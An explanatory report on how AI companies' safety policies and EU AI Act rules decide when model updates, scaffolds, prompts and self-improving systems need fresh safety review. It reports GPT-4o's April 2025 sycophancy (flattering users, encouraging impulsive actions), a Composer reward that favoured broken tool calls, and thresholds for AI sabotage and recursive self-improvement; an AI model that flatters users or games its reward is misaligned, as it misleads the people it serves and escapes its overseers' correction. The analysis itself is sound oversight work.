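Under a regular review, the company would have to show a reviewer the current version on fixed dates, for example every 90 days, and get permission to continue, whether or not anything had triggered a review. It couldn't avoid review by splitting an improvement into small steps. The reviewer could look at whatever seemed important, including user complaints or a fall in the share of responses with edits, and nobody would have to agree in advance on a measure of capability. Fixed dates are therefore the best of these remedies for finding the kind of drift that Composer showed.

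Scheduled reviews can miss large changes that happen between them. A system that improved by 1% a day would be almost two and a half times as capable by the next review, and a sudden jump in the first week would go unreviewed for nearly three months. At Composer's fastest pace, a developer could release 432 versions between two reviews, and an approved version could be replaced the same day. Shorter intervals reduce the risk but add unnecessary reviews of products that have barely changed. A developer who knows the review date can also delay a large change until the day after.

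### Approving the learning process

A human could instead approve the process that produces the updates, as with a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. For a model that keeps training, the approval would specify the data source, the reward, the tests each version must pass and how far it may change. Updates within those limits would need no further permission, much as medical device regulators already approve some changes in advance. Cursor would need one approval, compared with up to 1,752 if every weight change required its own. The approval would also come before the system improved, as the Beijing wording requires.

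A person can understand a training process without foreseeing what it will produce. Cursor's engineers designed a reward that encouraged broken tool calls, and an outside approver would probably have missed the flaw too. Fixing it meant changing the reward, which is part of the process. If that change needs new approval, the faulty reward stays in place until the approval is granted, unless the company may stop the updates and return to an approved version at any time. Users are also part of the process. If thousands of new customers start using Composer for a different kind of work, the model will learn from them even though nobody at Cursor has changed the training code.

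Some processes also improve themselves. SEAL's outer loop makes the model better at writing its own training data, and Lee and colleagues' model became a better judge of its own work. In SEAL, the researchers wrote the template that specifies what kind of notes the model should produce. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own templates as well, so an approval that listed the template as fixed would no longer describe the system.

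How long a process may run matters as much as its design. An approver who tested SEAL on single passages would have found a useful system with 47% accuracy, but in a test by Wang and colleagues, the same procedure left almost nothing after 100 passages. Limits on each update don't solve this. Zhang and Li allow an edit to change any table of weights by at most 10% of its size, measured at the start of each round, so five edits at the limit in the same direction could change a table by 61% of its original size (1.1^5 − 1 = 0.61). The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In an earlier session, the model that Fan and colleagues tested improved its accuracy by 1.1 points after changing two tables by 0.6% and 0.1%.

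## How AI companies decide which updates need a new safety review

Like Cursor, the developers of the largest models change their systems more often than anyone could review them in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary policy that names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains when staff will test for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes timelines for such tests in its list of features these policies tend to share.

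The policies differ somewhat from Beijing-style approval rules. The company's own executives approve changes, sometimes after they have taken effect, and the policies cover only extreme harm, which OpenAI defines as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the companies still had to decide which changes count, and Anthropic previously used a numerical threshold.

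### Effective compute and the six-month clock

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff made a quick preliminary check of new and existing models. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, the model had gained at least a factor of four in effective compute.
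- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the number of operations used in training with improvements in how efficiently training uses them. It expresses an improvement as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect, like the compute-equivalent gain in the paper by Davidson and colleagues that the policy links to. If a company doubles the compute and also finds a method that gets 1.5 times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is below the trigger. If the next version doubles the compute again, the total factor is 6 and the company must do the full assessment. Splitting the gain into two releases doesn't avoid the assessment, because Anthropic measured from the last fully assessed model.

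Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data such as code and science. For changes after pretraining, such as prompting and agent scaffolding, it relied on the six-month clock because it had no way to measure these gains more precisely.

Like any review on fixed dates, the clock ran the same however fast a system improved. At the 1% a day in the earlier example, a system would become 6 times as capable in 180 days. Anthropic's interval was originally three months, and the company doubled it in October 2024 because frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers, which are among the post-training gains the clock was meant to catch.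 Given that record, testing less often but more thoroughly was a reasonable choice, although it left a longer gap between tests.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment. The chief executive and this officer made the final decision. If they decided to deploy the model, they first had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

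The first frameworks of OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) also scheduled tests according to growth in effective compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since dropped that rule.

### Anthropic's regular reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month clock. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

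Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by sabotaging work or by automating research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

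Internal use therefore counts, but only above a certain level of risk. Anthropic's regular reports must at least cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such a model may already have been working for weeks when the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must also review decisions made since the last one to use such models internally, and judge whether they still seem reasonable. This review is a useful check on the company's judgment, but it comes too late to count as approval in the Beijing sense.

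The consequences of a review have also changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide how it affects development and deployment. If their justification relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

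Anthropic also has a threshold for when AI research becomes self-accelerating. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and "has proven difficult to operationalize". One version is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If training compute and efficiency normally each triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in the same year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant.

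### OpenAI's list of covered changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no clock. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model, meaning one of its most advanced, that it plans to release;
- any agentic system that substantially raises the limit of what AI can do, including important agents that only its own staff use;
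- a significant change in the conditions of use, such as publishing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune the model or adding major features, if the old safety reports no longer fit;
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

A new scaffold or tool could make an agent powerful enough to need a review, even if the model's weights stay the same. By default, smaller changes to the weights don't need one. If a model did not reach the "High" level, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned or distilled version unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

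The last example is circular, because an unexpected increase makes the tests compulsory, but staff discover the increase by running the tests. OpenAI could avoid this by running its automated tests, which it designed for frequent releases, on every update. That would take little work compared with a full review, but the framework requires the automated tests only for covered models.

OpenAI tries to anticipate later changes. Its testers use the strongest settings and the best scaffolds available, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in practice. It promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but only "as needed". Its framework sets no deadline for repeating a test with a better scaffold.

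At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework when it came out, and that some praised its clearer categories.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a separate danger. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that only the cybersecurity category calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. The Critical level begins when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the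 time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Development must then stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A company could make large gains in self-improvement between those two levels without needing anyone's approval for the model to continue the research.

### From release to training

In 2026 OpenAI began to move its reviews to an earlier stage. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

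By then OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, it monitors every use that involves tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

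This kind of monitoring covers changes that a review before release would miss, because it applies to what the whole system does, whatever scaffold or prompt it runs with. It takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. The work goes ahead until something looks wrong, so the monitoring isn't approval.

On 28 September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The training run itself would then trigger a review, which is much closer to what the Beijing wording requires. OpenAI was still writing the framework, which would not cover a new scaffold around a finished model.

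### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is based on levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. The company commits to detecting these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", according to its summary. This approach depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level, not how much it has changed. A weak model could become ten times better at chemistry and still be harmless, while a small gain could bring a stronger model to a dangerous level. This tracks the danger more closely than a fixed factor of four does, but staff need a new measurement, or a good forecast, to know how close the model is.

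Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover internal use in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the company already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached a relevant level. It now also reviews them before large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research. Version 3.1 merged the sections on AI research and misaligned models, and added one on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgment.

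### The eight test changes

The table applies Anthropic's two policies and OpenAI's framework to the eight changes to the software-repairing agent. It assumes that the model's developer also runs the agent, and it uses the most natural reading where the wording of these documents is ambiguous.

| Test change | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | Full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute | Analysis at release if significantly more capable | Covered if it is a frontier model for release |
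| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Fourfold gain or six-month clock | Analysis at release if significantly more capable | Covered if it yields a new frontier model or an unexpectedly large gain |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | Six-month clock | Analysis at release if significantly more capable | Usually no extra measures |
| Scaffold rewrite | Six-month clock | Next regular report | Covered if the agent substantially advances the frontier |
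| New tool | Six-month clock | Next regular report | Covered if it is a major feature that makes the old reports unsuitable |
| Saved memory | Unclear | Next regular report, at most | A single note is not covered; a new memory feature might be |
| Rewritten prompt | Six-month clock | Next regular report | Covered only if the agent substantially advances the frontier |
| More inference compute | Six-month clock, probably | Next regular report | Tests already use the strongest settings; a much higher limit might be covered |

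Google DeepMind treats every kind of change in the table the same way. A change matters if it brings the model to one of the capability levels, so the outcome depends on how often staff test the model and which tools and scaffolds they use.

Under their current rules, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare a system with the best existing system rather than with its own earlier versions. An agent that improves as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did needs no special review if the company has already assessed a stronger agent on the market. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work. But the earlier assessment covered a different system, and an agent with average scores may still have an unusual weakness or unusual access.

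Customers make many of these changes, and the developer may never hear about them. The 2025 Anthropic policy therefore required testers to allow for fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompts that a moderately well-funded group could use. The developer's one decision has to cover thousands of later changes by other people. These policies don't require anyone at the customer's company to approve changes, although European law adds some duties for companies that modify a model.

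### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Every trigger described so far depends on ability, computing power or time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused trouble for another reason. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that the model had already had five major updates since its launch.

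For these updates, OpenAI trained the model further, first fine-tuning it on examples of ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second account of the episode, the April version combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

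In the standard tests before release, the new version did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm, such as helping a malicious user. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concern was its tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the new version because of the evaluation results and the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

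OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger mental health. To reduce it quickly, staff first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On 28 April they began to restore the previous version.

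The company's first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised changes to training and system prompts. Willison found it "relatively thin". The second account was much more detailed and announced new review rules:

- Staff must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.
- Problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if nobody can measure them well and the user comparisons look good.
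- Testers' impressions count for more, and some users can volunteer to try a version early.
- The tests before release include sycophancy.
- OpenAI will announce even updates that it expects to be subtle.

OpenAI's framework for severe risks, published ten days before the update, gave no reason for a special review, because the update was incremental and nobody expected it to make the model better at biology, hacking or AI research. Anthropic's fourfold trigger would not have required a review either. A six-month deadline might have fallen at the right time by chance, but the assessment would have tested for help with weapons, not for flattery.

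The framework is a policy about mass deaths, so one can fairly argue that an overly agreeable chatbot falls outside it and should be fixed through the ordinary launch process. But a general approval rule that uses the word "improve" would give no clear answer in this case. Users in the trial preferred the new version, so the update was an improvement on one of the measures OpenAI trusted, though within days it had plainly made the model worse. A rule that covered any change in the model's behavior, better or worse, would have avoided the argument over whether the update was an improvement.

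People at OpenAI approved the update knowing that testers had doubts, but they gave more weight to the scores. A rule that only required human approval would not have changed the outcome. The new rules are better because they specify what the approver must consider and make clear that a concern is enough to refuse an update, even if it is poorly measured.

The repair shows a problem with strict rules about prompts. OpenAI's fastest fix was to add a few sentences to the system prompt, and it then went back to the old weights. If both steps had needed a full review, millions of people would have kept using the faulty version while they waited. As with Composer's faulty rewards, the developer needs to be able to restore an approved version immediately, and perhaps to make a temporary emergency change to a prompt, with the review afterwards.

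### Whether GPT-4.1 was new enough for a report

In the same month, OpenAI had a dispute about what counts as a new model. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to software developers. The model was better at programming than GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not publish a system card, the report on safety tests that usually accompanies its major models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

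Critics replied that system cards are the main way outsiders learn what tests a company has done. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noted that the cards are voluntary but that OpenAI had made transparency commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that reports matter more for more capable models. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, answered that the model added no new ways to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, the company's strongest reasoning model. OpenAI also began publishing some safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1, on a shared web page.

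OpenAI's answer makes sense under its own framework. If o3 is at least as capable in every dangerous area and has passed its tests, a weaker model is unlikely to reach a level that o3 did not. The framework also commits OpenAI to publishing results only for "major deployments", and a missing report doesn't prove that the tests weren't done. But "not more intelligent" describes general ability, and a model can be weaker overall yet better at one kind of task or easier to prompt into giving a harmful answer. Only test results would show whether either was true here. Outsiders also could not check the comparison on release day, because o3 and its system card came out two days later.

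The critics compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, the model it improved on, while OpenAI compared it with its strongest existing model. Both comparisons are useful, and a company could be required to publish a short note giving both whenever it decides that a release doesn't need a full report. The note would take little work, since the company must already have compared the models to reach its decision.

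## European Union law: the one-third compute test and substantial modification

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their safety policies at any time, but companies that sell AI in the European Union must also follow its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build it into their products. A system is the finished product, and the strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants.

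The heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

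### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained. The Act recognises that this can produce a new model but doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The Commission offers a numerical test as an indication. If C is the compute that went into the original model and M is the training compute for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when:

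M > C / 3

The Commission chose a fraction so that the test would treat large and small models alike. Training takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning the same model on d tokens takes about 6 × P × d, so P cancels out and the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute, M / C, equals d / D. In a simple case, the modifier therefore exceeds the threshold if it trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

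Suppose a developer trained a model with 250 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The one-third threshold is then 10^25 operations, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations uses a thirtieth as much compute as the original training, which is well below the threshold. A company that writes a new scaffold for the model uses no training compute, so it stays below the threshold however much the scaffold improves the agent.

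A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it. In that case, the Commission replaces C with a fixed figure. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Oddly, a company that modified the model in the example with 5 × 10^24 operations would be above the threshold if it didn't know the original model's compute and below it if it did.

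The threshold is also inexact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a modification reported at 9 × 10^24 operations may have used more than 10^25. The guidelines leave open whether a company has to add its successive modifications together. Three rounds of 5 × 10^24 operations would each use a sixth of the original compute, but together they would use half.

### Counting self-generated data

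The Commission's method of counting compute is stricter about self-generated data than about most other things. For a model with systemic risk, the total includes the compute used to produce any non-public data for training, including data the developer then discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the developer must count the compute for writing all 100. Writing a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so if the answers are equally long, the total is more than four times the compute of the training alone.

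Other ways of improving a model add less to its compute total. When a small model learns to imitate a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model doesn't count. Neither does the compute for training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, or for experiments that yield only knowledge. A better training method found through such experiments can make every later model more capable without adding to its total.

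### One model throughout its life

The one-third test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. The Commission's reason is that developers compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's answers, which makes it hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that the final text explicitly limits the compute threshold to downstream companies.

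The rule is lopsided. A provider could use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and the Commission would still treat the result as the same model, while an outsider would have a new model after using a third of the original training compute. The rule would simplify matters for a product like Cursor's Composer, though. If Cursor had done the pretraining itself, all of Composer's versions would count as one model, so nobody would need to decide which version was new, and Cursor's duties as provider would continue throughout the model's lifetime.

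Compute spent on updates also counts toward the 10^25-operation threshold. A provider whose model starts below it must track the model's actual and expected compute throughout its lifecycle. If pretraining took 8 × 10^24 operations and continual learning adds 10^23 a month, the model reaches the threshold after 20 months, however small each update was. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Adding up compute is a sensible way to account for many small updates, but it doesn't measure what they achieved.

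### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It expected few modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold in 2025, but more to reach it later as companies use more compute to modify models. A modifier who becomes a provider needs to document only the changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

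If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier above the one-third threshold takes on many more obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. This implies that the original provider should account for ordinary fine-tuning in its own assessment, and that the modifier takes over only for very large changes. This is a better reason for the high threshold than the burden of paperwork, because a provider with a large safety team can test for common modifications more easily than thousands of its customers can.

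Critics object that compute is a poor sign of risk. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, argue that some changes take little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. They add that downstream companies may struggle to measure compute. The low-compute gains that Davidson and colleagues measured support the first point. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable one for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

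Defenders of the guidelines can answer that the one-third threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, so a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous could still count. However, the Commission's shorter answers describe the threshold as though it were the rule, and a company that has used 1% of the original compute has little reason to consider whether its change is significant. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

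Endal and colleagues describe two companies that do not consider themselves providers of a general-purpose model, because neither has changed the underlying model significantly. One sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to which it has added its own prompts and a search of each customer's documents. The other, the Swiss company Unique AI, builds agents for banks and insurers, with chains of prompts, document search and a tool that turns requests into database queries. The companies' view seems right under the guidelines, which treat modification mainly as further training. But it means that the prompts, scaffold and tools can all change without anyone taking on a model provider's duties.

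### Changes that reopen a risk assessment

The original provider of a model with systemic risk has to consider many of the changes that the one-third test misses. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a provider can meet its duties. The Code is voluntary, but Endal and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also took part in the Beijing meeting. The Code's description of "loss of control" resembles the Beijing line because it lists risks including self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

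A provider that follows the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the company's view that the systemic risks are acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions under which that view would no longer hold. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples include:

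- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access, such as through further training after pretraining, additional tools or more inference compute;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better testing methods that suggest the earlier assessment was materially wrong;
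- one of the conditions that the provider itself identified in the report.

These triggers don't depend on where a change is stored or how much compute it took. A better scaffold could count even if the provider wasn't involved, because it may show that the original tests underestimated the model. The list also includes tendencies, so a change for the worse can require an update. A change like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic could require one, but the provider would have to judge whether flattery on that scale affected a systemic risk.

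The weak point is that the Code sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change. A provider that judges a change immaterial doesn't have to update its report immediately. Even if it makes only smaller changes, it must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It may skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

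### Before or after the change

The deadline depends on who makes the change and whether the changed model reaches the market. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process applies before a new model's release or a significant update. In other cases, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

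If a provider plans to give its model a tool that controls servers, and the tool would undermine the existing risk assessment, the provider must complete a new assessment before launch. If a customer adds the same tool, the provider can reassess the risk only after finding out, when the agent may have been using the tool for weeks. The rule about launches also doesn't cover an agent that writes its own tools inside the provider's laboratory, although recursive self-improvement would probably begin there.

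Some rules apply even to laboratory use. Under the Code, a provider may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and it must run lighter tests at chosen points along the way. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The Commission's guidelines support this in some cases, because they treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

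None of this requires the authorities' approval before launch. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under the Code, a report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, and the AI Office normally receives an update within five business days of that. With the AI Office's consent, a provider acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days late. A regulator may therefore read about a change after customers have started using it. It can then demand safeguards or a recall, which gives the company a strong reason to be careful.

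### The software agent under European law

The table shows how the rules for models apply to the eight changes to the software-repairing agent, assuming that the underlying model has systemic risk and that its original provider follows the Code.

| Test change | Another company makes the change | The original provider makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | The company is the provider of its own model, and the one-third test doesn't apply | A new model, with a full assessment before release |
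| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | New provider above a third of the original compute | Same model; reassessment if the change materially undermines the risk justification |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | Same test, and the compute for writing private data counts | Same as for reinforcement learning |
| Scaffold rewrite | No training compute, so below the line | Reassessment if it materially changes the risk |
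| New tool | No training compute, so below the line | Named in the Code as a possible reason for reassessment |
| Saved memory | No training compute, so below the line | Reassessment only if the effect on risk is material, which is unlikely for one note |
| Rewritten prompt | No training compute, so below the line | Reassessment if material; the report must include the system prompt |
| More inference compute | No training compute, so below the line | Named in the Code as a possible reason for reassessment |

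Responsibility therefore depends heavily on who owns the model. If the original provider makes the agent twice as good with a new scaffold, it has to consider whether its risk assessment still holds, but a customer who writes the same scaffold has no such duty under the rules for models. The provider is supposed to notice the customer's change by monitoring how people use the model, but it may see little of a customer's private software.

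### Revisions in 2026

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had listed a review of its compute thresholds among the year's priorities in an internal note, and had given lower priority to work on criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate, because criteria based on what a model can do would address the critics' complaint more directly than a new compute threshold. The review does not appear to have changed the one-third test so far, but the guidelines allow the Commission to amend or withdraw them as technology and the market develop.

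CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises further answers from the AI Office. According to these answers, a modifier's duties depend on the extent of the modification and on who controls the resulting system. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them after August 2026, with formal powers in reserve. Companies may learn more from these private discussions than from the published text. The discussions may produce sensible decisions about particular changes, but other companies can't easily learn from decisions that stay private.

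### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the Act asks whether a change is a "substantial modification", a test that doesn't mention compute or capability. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for accuracy, data quality, human oversight and other matters. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

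According to the current text of the law in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. So does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must normally give the new provider information and technical access.

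*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer then starts using the system to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges applicants from videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.

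Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system every year on the latest applications, which could slightly alter how well it works for different groups. Or it might use a setting the vendor provides to lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. CERRE notes that this could change the system's risks without any change to its code or training data. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and the classification would again depend on what the first assessment had anticipated.

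This test can cover changes to weights, tools, prompts and settings, and a change can meet it without improving the system. But it applies only to uses the Act treats as high-risk, so the software-repairing agent could rewrite itself completely without meeting it, unless it worked in an area such as the safety of critical infrastructure.

The idea of an intended purpose is also hard to apply to agents. An assistant with access to a company's files might begin ranking job applicants without being asked, because this helps with a broader task. CERRE considers the rule about changing a system's purpose poorly suited to such cases because it depends on somebody making a deliberate choice. A general-purpose assistant also usually has no earlier conformity assessment to compare it with.

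### Later dates under the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other European laws already regulate. The Omnibus did not change the first paragraph of Article 25, under which anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

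Systems in use before those dates are generally covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although Mayer Brown finds it unclear how this applies to public authorities. An employer with an old recruitment system could therefore stay outside the rules by leaving the system's design unchanged. This spares companies from reassessing every system at once, but gives them a reason to delay redesigns that would make old systems safer.

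*Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu). CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. Until they appear, providers have to decide for themselves how much retraining or reconfiguration is routine.

### Changes determined in advance

The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn while in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could specify that a recruitment system will retrain every month on new applications, and could set the tests each version must pass and limits on how far its results for different groups may vary. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment.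 American regulators use a similar plan for medical devices.

The exception gives providers a choice that CERRE calls strategic. A narrow first assessment is easier to complete but leads to more reassessments later, and some of that work may fall on customers. A broad assessment covers more changes, but the provider must show that the system will meet the requirements across the whole range. For many high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider agrees to the range. When an independent body must certify a product, as with many medical devices, the process is much closer to approval.

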